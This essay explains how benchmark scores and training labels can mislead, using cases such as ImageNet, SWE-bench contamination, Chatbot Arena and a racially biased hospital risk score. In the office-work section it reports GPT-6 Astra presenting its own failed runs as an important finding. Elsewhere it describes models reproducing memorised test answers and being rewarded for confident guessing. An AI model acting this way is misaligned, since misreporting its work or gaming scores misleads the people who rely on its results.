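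The theorem concerns which model is better, not how accurate either is, so with q = 0.8 even a perfect classifier would score only 80%. The advice also fails if unlabelled examples are expensive, as X-rays of a rare disease are, or if the label errors favour the worse model, which can happen when a model has learned the same mistakes from ImageNet's training labels. It also assumes that each example has a right answer. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* also points out that majority labels hide disagreement about categories such as "toxic". Testing whether a model captures that disagreement requires several ratings per comment.

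### Does a test set wear out?

All these calculations assume that nobody used the test examples to build the models. In practice, researchers test a model, change it, test it again and publish the version with the best score. Textbooks have warned against this for decades and recommend keeping test data in a "vault" until the end, but machine learning researchers post their test data online.

Repeated submissions to the same test can produce a high score even when the answers are random. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of coin-toss answers to a yes-or-no test with 10,000 examples. By luck, about half of the sets score slightly above 50%. The person keeps those, reverses every answer in the others and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. Each set now agrees with the test labels about 50.4% of the time, and combining these small advantages gives the vote a score of about 60%. On new examples,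 the vote is still right half the time.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) estimates how far scores on a test set of n examples can be off. If people choose k models without looking at the test set, the error is at most about √(ln(k)/n). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow to about √(k/n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, these limits are 2.6 and 32 percentage points.

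Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set to measure how much a decade of competition had overfitted classifiers to the original one. They took 10,000 pictures from the same photo site and a similar period, and gave crowd workers the original instructions. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes.

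Accuracy fell for every model on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

| Model | Original ImageNet test | New test | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
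| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

The changes at the top are well within the margin of error, which is about one point either way for the new test.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts: random variation in the new sample, overfitting to the old test pictures, and a difference in difficulty between the old pictures and the new ones. Random variation is too small to explain 11 points. Overfitting should have hurt recent models most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. On ImageNet the opposite happened. A straight line fits the results well:

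new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each one-point gain on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new test. That leaves harder pictures as the likely cause of the lower scores on the new test. When it included only the easiest candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test.

Contests on the website Kaggle provide a second check. Entrants can see their scores on one test set throughout a contest, but the organisers determine the winner with a separate set that they use only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the rankings from the two sets in more than a hundred contests and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting.

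Researchers do not fully understand why reusing a test set does so little harm. Part of the reason is that real models, unlike random guesses, make similar mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. Publishing habits may also help, since researchers mostly report a model only if it beats the previous record by a clear margin. Avrim Blum and Hardt turned this habit into an algorithm for running a leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin, and they proved that the best score then stays accurate.

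Model rankings can stay the same even when the pictures change. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset that Hardt's group designed to match ImageNet in size and number of classes but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. Its pictures come from a web crawl, and the group selected them only by the text of their captions. When the researchers trained the well-known model designs from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

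Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, and that accuracy figures mean little outside the test that produced them. The evidence for image classifiers supports this and also shows why every team has to use the same test. If each team had collected its own pictures, even as carefully as Recht and colleagues did, ten-point differences between the tests would have hidden most of the differences between the models.

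### Language models and the published test

According to *Position* (2025), a critique of testing AI with human exams, rankings are stable only when all the models learn from the same data. The models competing on ImageNet did, but developers of language models each choose their own training text, often from the web, where many test questions and answers are available. Researchers call it *contamination* when test material gets into the training data.

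SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. It consists of 500 tasks from real open-source projects, and a model completes a task if its code change passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required an option that the problem statement did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 included it after recalling, in its written reasoning, roughly which later release of the software had introduced it.

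Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for example because a function did not have the expected name. If those 82 problems could not be solved honestly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further gains would come partly from models having memorised the answers.

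OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that one review judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken and another judged 249 broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 passes, in eight months. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 passes came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks accepted incomplete fixes and others rejected correct ones, so it is hard to tell whether the score is too high or too low.

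One way to avoid contamination is to ask questions that nobody has answered. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in a form that a computer can check. Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, suggests instead training every model on the same practice material just before the test. A model that had already trained on similar material then loses much of its advantage.

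Hardt also warns about benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third, and the overall ranking adds up each model's places, with the lowest total first. A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A leads. Then two weaker models enter. They finish below both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

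Developers can also choose which scores the public sees. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having visitors vote for one of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the highest of their scores would on average be about two standard errors above their true score. On a test with 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy, that is a gain of 2.5 points from luck. Real versions differ in quality, so picking the highest scorer also finds a better model, and new votes after release would correct some of the inflated score. But a company that may submit only one version gets neither the gain from luck nor the chance to pick a better model.

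Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, so they have an interest in the outcome, though working there also gave them the experience that led to the study.

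A score can also depend on the software around the model. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that a benchmark's operator had recorded two scores for an OpenAI model on the same puzzles, 62.7% with the operator's standard software and 99.9% with a provider adapter. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the 99.9%. A reader who compares that figure with another model's standard score may rank the two models wrongly.

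### A clear score can still be invalid

The sofa detector's 95% on the customers' photographs is a clear score because anyone can recompute it, but it does not show that the program recognises cats.

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the missing step by comparing benchmarks with psychological tests. An IQ test records answers to questions, and psychologists need further assumptions to infer anything about intelligence. In the same way, a benchmark measures how well a set of models F predicts certain labels. Writing M(F) for that measurement, A for the extra assumptions and I for the conclusion, they require that

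M(F) and A together imply I

Concluding that a model will do equally well on new examples from the same source assumes that the test examples are independent of the models, that they are drawn at random from that source, and that there are enough of them. Contamination violates the first assumption. Stronger conclusions need *construct validity*, which the previous section discussed for toxicity labels, and the assumptions they require depend on the conclusion.

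ImageNet can show progress in image classification only if its categories and pictures represent that task reasonably well and similar benchmarks give similar results. ImageNot is evidence that similar benchmarks do give similar results. A government that uses a benchmark to choose a weather model instead needs a score that reflects the consequences of forecasting errors, because the model with the smallest average error in temperature could still be the worst at predicting storms.

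Low scores also need careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives, and every model did poorly. Some took this as a sign that life outcomes are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that the sample may have been too small or the survey may have missed important facts, and that both possibilities must be ruled out before drawing that conclusion.

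### When guessing pays

The scoring rule can make a score invalid even if every question and label is good. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common benchmarks encourage models to state falsehoods with confidence. Most of the benchmarks they examined give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

Under that rule, a model that is right with probability p gains p points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Guessing therefore pays at any confidence above zero. Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the instructions. The expected score for answering becomes

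p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, published a comparison of two of its models on short factual questions. The first answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The second answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The usual score puts the first model ahead by 2 points. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the second model leads by −56 to −201 per 100 questions. The exact threshold hardly matters for this pair, since any t above about 4% puts the second model ahead.

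Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected to the proposal in 2025, in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, arguing that users would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer, and that estimating confidence properly takes more computing power. The objection concerns what companies would do with a more honest model and does not dispute the arithmetic. It is weaker when a wrong guess could kill a patient, as when a doctor asks about a dose, than when someone wants a film recommendation.

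The penalty also helps only if a model can judge its own chances. A model that is 90% confident but right half the time will still answer, and with a penalty of 3 it will lose an average of one point per question. The new rule would at least make that overconfidence visible in the score, unlike the old rule.

### Mathematics problems and office work

Two results from autumn 2026 show how far a benchmark score can diverge from useful work. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, contains research-level problems with answers that a program can check. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a story from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI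 had solved before.

Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The difference in model versions does not explain the contrast. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra itself met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task it had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This kind of mistake can't happen on a Tier 4 problem, because the question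 is already set and has one right answer.

The contrast is therefore good evidence against inferring that a model that solves research-level mathematics can also do a research assistant's job. Even benchmark scores differ by field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has a record score on Epoch's mathematics index but ranks behind Fable 5.1 on the programming index.

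Despite this contrast, the mathematics score may reflect real ability, since GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve open problems, whose solutions no model could have memorised. The models may also be useful in an office, where a draft that meets two thirds of the requirements could still save a colleague time.

The two results are also scored differently. FrontierMath reports the share of problems solved, while Epoch's standard requires a model to meet every requirement of a task. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 65% of the time would complete the task about 1.3% of the time. A model that met each one 90% of the time would complete it 35% of the time. The number of completed tasks can therefore stay at zero for a long time while the model's work improves, and then rise quickly.

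Epoch's choice of tasks also contributed to the zero. The study originally included making basic charts, but Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

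## When the label stands in for something else

A label can be an accurate record and still differ from what people want predicted. A hospital's accounts show exactly what it spent on a patient, but spending is not the same as the patient's need for care. A *proxy* is a recorded quantity used as the label in place of the intended target. Examples in *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) include medical costs as a proxy for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness, and supervisors' reviews for job performance.

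### The gap between two averages

Let Y be the proxy and T the intended target. For quantities such as dollars, engineers usually train with the squared difference between prediction and label as the loss. The best possible prediction for an input x is then the average proxy among such inputs, written E[Y | x]. People want the average intended target, E[T | x]. The difference between the two is the proxy gap:

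gap(x) = E[Y | x] − E[T | x]

The error of any model f, measured against what people want, has two parts:

f(x) − E[T | x] = (f(x) − E[Y | x]) + gap(x)

The part in brackets is the model's error on the proxy, which more examples and a better model can shrink towards zero. The gap does not contain f, so improving the model does not change it.

Suppose a model is meant to predict the value of the care a patient needs, but its label is what the hospital spends. If spending fell $2,000 short of need for everyone, the model would still rank patients correctly, and the hospital could correct the amounts by adding $2,000 to every prediction. Now suppose the shortfall is $500 for patients who live nearby and $4,000 for those who live far away. A distant patient who needs $12,000 of care gets a prediction of $8,000, and a nearby patient who needs $9,000 gets $8,500. A programme that gave its one free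 place to the patient with the higher prediction would choose the nearby patient, who needs less care.

The gap between a proxy and its target can vary without changing how people are ranked. If spending were always 80% of need, ranking patients by either would give the same order. The ranking becomes distorted when patients with the same need have different expected spending. Purely random differences between spending and need would average out, as random label errors do, and leave no gap.

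An ordinary test does not reveal the gap between the label and what it stands for, because test data usually get their labels by the same process as training data, as Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. Checking the labels for mistakes would not help the hospital either, because its accounts are correct.

### Healthcare costs as a measure of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured such a gap in a commercial risk score that affected millions of American patients (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019). Health systems use these scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer dedicated nurses, extra appointments and better-coordinated treatment. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

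The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, from 2013 to 2015. They had the scores, the inputs, the label and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get together for a commercial product. The inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for those who scored above the 55th.

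The score looked accurate and fair when judged only by cost, the label it was trained to predict. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The health of Black and white patients with the same score differed much more. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score.

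Both results arise because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same predicted cost, and a more accurate cost model would not have changed that. Overall averages hide this difference because Black patients cost more than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540 a year) but also had more chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20).

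All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare keep poorer patients from appointments, and that discrimination and mistrust of doctors reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

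To show how much the gap mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure describes the size of the disparity. It does not predict what a new model would achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model would have to forecast.

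### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on two thirds of the data, changing only the label. They tested each model on the remaining third by looking at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
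| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and none did badly on the others. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the third. Someone who compared only the models' accuracy could have thought the choice of label mattered little.

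Predicting cost had some justification, since care management is partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they raise spending on primary care, so even a buyer who cared only about money would have had reason to prefer avoidable cost as the label.

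The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

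Because little besides the label changed, this is good evidence that the label caused most of the disparity. It is weaker evidence that the new score captures need, because success was judged by a health measure much like the one in the new label. A count of conditions is also a proxy, since it gives mild and severe illnesses the same weight and misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people with poor access to care. When the study appeared, the researchers were working unpaid with the company to include better health measures in a future version.

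Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

### How proxies get chosen

Cost was convenient because insurers already record it for every patient. A company's data science team also chose a convenient label in a car-finance project that Passi and Barocas observed during six months of fieldwork with the team. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025) summarise the case in an early version of *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*. The team wanted to match borrowers with car dealers by predicting whether a dealer would approve a finance request. It did not have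 all the dealers' decisions, so it predicted the borrower's credit score, which an analyst knew was important for approval. But a borrower has the same credit score at every dealer, so the score alone cannot show which dealer is the better match.

In other projects, the best target is available but too hard to predict. For example, a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is more useful 12 hours ahead than 3 hours ahead. But the signs are fainter that early, so a model that predicts sepsis 3 hours ahead may help more patients.

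The definition of the task also determines how rare the positive cases are. Guo and colleagues report that Lauritsen and colleagues compared four ways to set up sepsis prediction, and that the ratio of positive to negative examples ranged from 1:15 to 1:750. Suppose a model catches 80% of the positive cases and raises a false alarm for 5% of the negative ones. It would raise about one false alarm for every correct alarm at 1:15, and about 47 at 1:750. Nurses would soon ignore the alarms at 1:750, even if that setup's target was closer to what they wanted.

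For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they choose what a model should predict. The data scientists usually started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, rather than starting with a concept and collecting data to measure it. Besides validity, they considered how well a model could predict the target, how simple the target was, what resources it would require, and whether it would work at other sites.

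The data scientists were stricter about some of these criteria than others. One went ahead with a project only if the model's AUC reached 0.7. Nobody described a similar cut-off for validity, and several were willing to relax that criterion when the stakes were low or the alternative was too complicated. This is probably because predictive performance can be summarised in one number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

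The data scientists often borrowed a target from earlier projects or combined several outcomes into one. For example, one defined "academic work ethic" as the difference between a student's school grades and the grades predicted from their test scores. Others replaced a target that did not work. A researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. The inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the new target's definition, so a good score might be weak evidence that the model could foresee complications. The researcher accepted this because the project only had to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model meant for a clinic.

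### Forty-eight students choose a target

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested this pull towards predictable targets in an experiment with 48 students, all of whom had taken at least a machine learning course or tutorial. The experiment used four ways of presenting the options. The early version of the paper reported 20 participants and two ways of presenting the options.

The participants imagined working for a university that wanted to find students whose mental health or academic performance had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could choose any of ten yes-or-no survey answers as the label, or join two with "or", which made 55 candidates. Some candidates for mental health, such as frequent worry about it, were plainly relevant, while others, such as frequent hand-washing, were not. When a participant examined a candidate, the software showed what share of the positive cases a model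 could find.

Each participant did two tasks with different versions of the software. One version offered no recommendations. Another ranked the candidates by predictive performance, and a third ranked them by relevance, which it estimated from how similar the candidate's wording was to the goal's. The fourth recommended candidates for which no alternative was better on both measures, and showed both scores.

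Participants who saw no relevance scores chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant, whether they had the performance ranking or no recommendations at all. Those without recommendations tended to start with relevant candidates and drift towards predictable ones. Participants did not seem to notice the difference, since on average they rated their final choice "moderately relevant" whichever version they had used.

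This result could have been partly circular, because the researchers judged the choices using the same relevance scores that some participants had seen. They repeated the analysis with relevance scores based on participants' own comparisons of candidates. The performance ranking still led to less relevant choices than either version that showed relevance. The evidence that the version without recommendations also led to less relevant choices became weaker, with a p-value of 0.066 for the comparison with the version that showed both scores.

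The experiment supports showing relevance next to performance, but it does not prove that fast feedback causes the drift, because all four versions gave fast feedback. The researchers also designed the choices so that relevance and performance conflicted. For the academic task, they gave the mental health data new names and assigned the most relevant one to the answer that was hardest to predict. The results therefore do not show how often real projects face this conflict. They also do not show whether experienced professionals would behave like students.

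### Does the model predict something else better?

Suppose a law school worries that a model of academic success mostly predicts applicants' race. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts permissible outcomes, such as grades, better than an impermissible one, such as race. Psychologists call this property *discriminant validity*, a part of construct validity. Finding that the predictions correlate with race is not enough to confirm the school's worry, because race and grades may be correlated in the data, and then accurate predictions of grades would correlate with race too.

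The test converts the model's score into a probability for each outcome separately, using a reserved part of the data. For each person in the rest of the data, it calculates the loss on each outcome and ranks the outcomes from best predicted (1) to worst. With three permissible outcomes and one impermissible one, the impermissible outcome would have an average rank of 2.5 if the model predicted all four equally well. The model passes if the average rank is higher than 2.5 by more than chance can explain. If there is only one permissible outcome, the test compares the two losses directly.

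Coston trained a model on admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades would be above the median. A test compared how well the model predicted permissible outcomes (first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam) with how well it predicted gender and race. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of people, but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%.

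The 91% is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93% of the people in the data were white. After the conversion, a model that gave everyone the same score would output 0.93 for "white" and 0.5 for "grades above the median". For a white student, the loss would be −ln(0.93) = 0.07 on race and −ln(0.5) = 0.69 on first-year grades. Race would appear better predicted than first-year grades for 93% of people, even though the scores contained no information about either. The conversion does not remove this effect, although Coston uses it partly to keep differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison.

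The AUC is better evidence, since random guessing gives 0.5 no matter how common the outcome is. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.50 for gender, which supports Coston's concern. The case against a second model, which Coston trained to hide race, is less clear. It also failed, but its scores were less correlated with race (0.10) than with first-year grades (0.16).

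Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, on records from Broward County, Florida. The test did not show that COMPAS predicted re-arrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25. The comparison with race was borderline, with a p-value of 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025.

Failing the test is inconclusive, as Coston stresses, because the sample may be too small. Passing does not show that the model captures the intended target, because the test assumes without checking that the permissible outcome is a good measure of that target. A model could predict re-arrest better than race and still be a poor guide to who commits crimes. The hospital's risk score might well have passed with cost as the permissible outcome.

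### When another input makes the model worse

Adding inputs can change the proxy gap, though adding examples does not, because both averages in its definition depend on which inputs the model receives. Engineers often include every available input on the assumption that useless ones do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this assumption can fail when the label is a proxy.

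The main example is arrests used as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people were each arrested twice last year. Police make an arrest for one offence in two where the first person lives, and for one in four where the second lives. The first person therefore committed about 4 offences and the second about 8. Suppose also that people's offending tends to move halfway towards the average of 6 offences a year.

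| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model that uses only the number of past arrests gives both people the same prediction. Adding the neighbourhood improves its predictions of arrest, and it correctly gives the first person a higher chance of arrest. But the first person is less likely to reoffend, so a judge who reads the output as a risk of crime is worse off than with the simpler model.

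Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general formula for this effect. Let G be the amount by which the extra input reduces the squared error on the proxy. Let C be the average covariance between the new predictions and the intended target among people who looked identical to the old model. Then

change in squared error on the intended target = G − 2C

G is never negative, so the extra input helps only if C is more than half of G. If C is zero or negative, the input makes predictions of the intended target worse, and it does more harm the more it improves predictions of the proxy. In the simplest case, engineers should leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, its correlations with the proxy and the intended target have opposite signs. If the proxy differs from the intended target only by independent random noise, the usual advice holds and extra inputs generally help.

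The same researchers returned to the hospital case, using artificial data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate the original records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and the other with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the number of places in the programme. It also enrolled more Black patients. This suggests that dropping inputs can make up for some of the loss from a poor label when nobody has a better one, although the data were artificial and the researchers treated a count of diseases as the true need.

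### When a proxy is good enough

Data scientists could reply that this standard is impossible to meet. No database has a column for health or learning, so any model in these fields has to predict a proxy. Doctors and teachers who decide without a model also rely on imperfect signs. A model trained on a rough proxy may still lead to better decisions than having no model, as the sepsis example suggests.

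Proxies are unavoidable, but each one needs evidence that it is good enough, and a high overall correlation with the intended target is not sufficient. Cost and health were strongly correlated in the hospital, yet the score was seriously misleading about Black patients.

A better check is to measure the intended target more directly for a small sample of people. A data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether changes to an online learning platform helped weak readers. The team had reading test scores from only a few schools, so they used pupils' performance on an early lesson instead, after checking that it predicted the scores reasonably well at those schools. The data scientist thought this was sufficient for evaluating lessons but would have set a higher standard for a university admissions model.

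Such a check should compare groups of people with the same score, because the harm comes from a gap that varies between groups. It needs far fewer examples than training does. Suppose a hospital carefully examines 200 patients from each of two groups, all with similar scores, and the number of chronic conditions has a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 3 × √(2/200) = 0.3. A difference of one condition, like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found, would be more than three standard errors, so the hospital would be unlikely to miss it. But the hospital has to choose which groups to compare, and it would not notice a gap that affects some other group.

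Engineers can also train models on several reasonable proxies that have different weaknesses. If the models select mostly the same people, the choice of proxy matters less, unless all the proxies share a flaw. At the hospital, the share of Black patients among those selected ranged from 14.1% to 26.7% depending on the proxy, so the choice mattered.

For some targets, such as crimes that nobody reports, it may be impossible to get even a small sample of true answers. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating the intended target under a range of plausible assumptions. They did this with records of 25,918 felony arrests, using invented rates of reoffending. Adding the neighbourhood as an input made the model worse if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and arrest record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to.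 The arrest records alone could not show which assumption was true.

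## When past decisions have altered the outcome

A label can record the right quantity without error and still mislead, because an earlier decision helped produce it. For example, a hospital's records show whether patients died under the treatment they received, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen under each option. Replacing a poor proxy, such as healthcare cost, with a direct measure of health does not solve this problem. Decisions can change an outcome through treatment or prevent anyone from observing it. Decisions made in response to a prediction can also change the outcome it was meant to predict.

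### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

In the 1990s an American research project tested whether models could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues built eight models from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others. The models used what doctors knew when a patient first arrived to predict whether the patient would die.

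*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program, which learned readable if-then rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. The explanation was that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than average. A talk summary, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that they probably also sought help sooner. This explanation rests on the doctors' knowledge of their own practice, since nobody tested it by withholding care.

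Some invented numbers show how the error arises. Suppose that every asthma patient receives intensive care and the other patients receive ordinary care.

| | Deaths without intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Other patients | 10% | not observed | 10% |

A model trained on these records ranks asthma patients as the safest. If the hospital relied on it and sent 1,000 of them home, about 200 would die instead of 50. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because the death rate among asthma patients in the test data would also be 5%.

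The project's members decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could have dealt with asthma, for example by removing it from the inputs, though even that might not have been enough, because a network could partly infer asthma from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which were also inputs. They worried mainly that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The members chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let people see the weight and change it.

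Caruana and colleagues later used the same training and test patients to build a more accurate but still readable model. Of these 14,199 patients, 10.86% had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. An expert can delete such an effect or reverse it, but must also decide how large the reversed effect should be, because the records do not show this.

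### The outcome under which conditions?

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this kind of error *target specification bias*, a mismatch between the quantity decision-makers have in mind and the one the labels record. It typically arises because labels describe what actually happened, whereas decision-makers want to know what would happen under conditions they specify, such as the same care for every patient.

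The recorded death rate for patients with features x is an average over the treatments t that they received:

P(death | x) = sum over t of P(t | x) × P(death | x, t)

The factor P(t | x) describes how doctors assign treatment, not the patients' health. In the invented example, if 90% of asthma patients had received intensive care and the rest had been equally ill, the recorded death rate would have been 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Asthma patients would appear to be at lower risk than the others if more than two thirds of them received intensive care.

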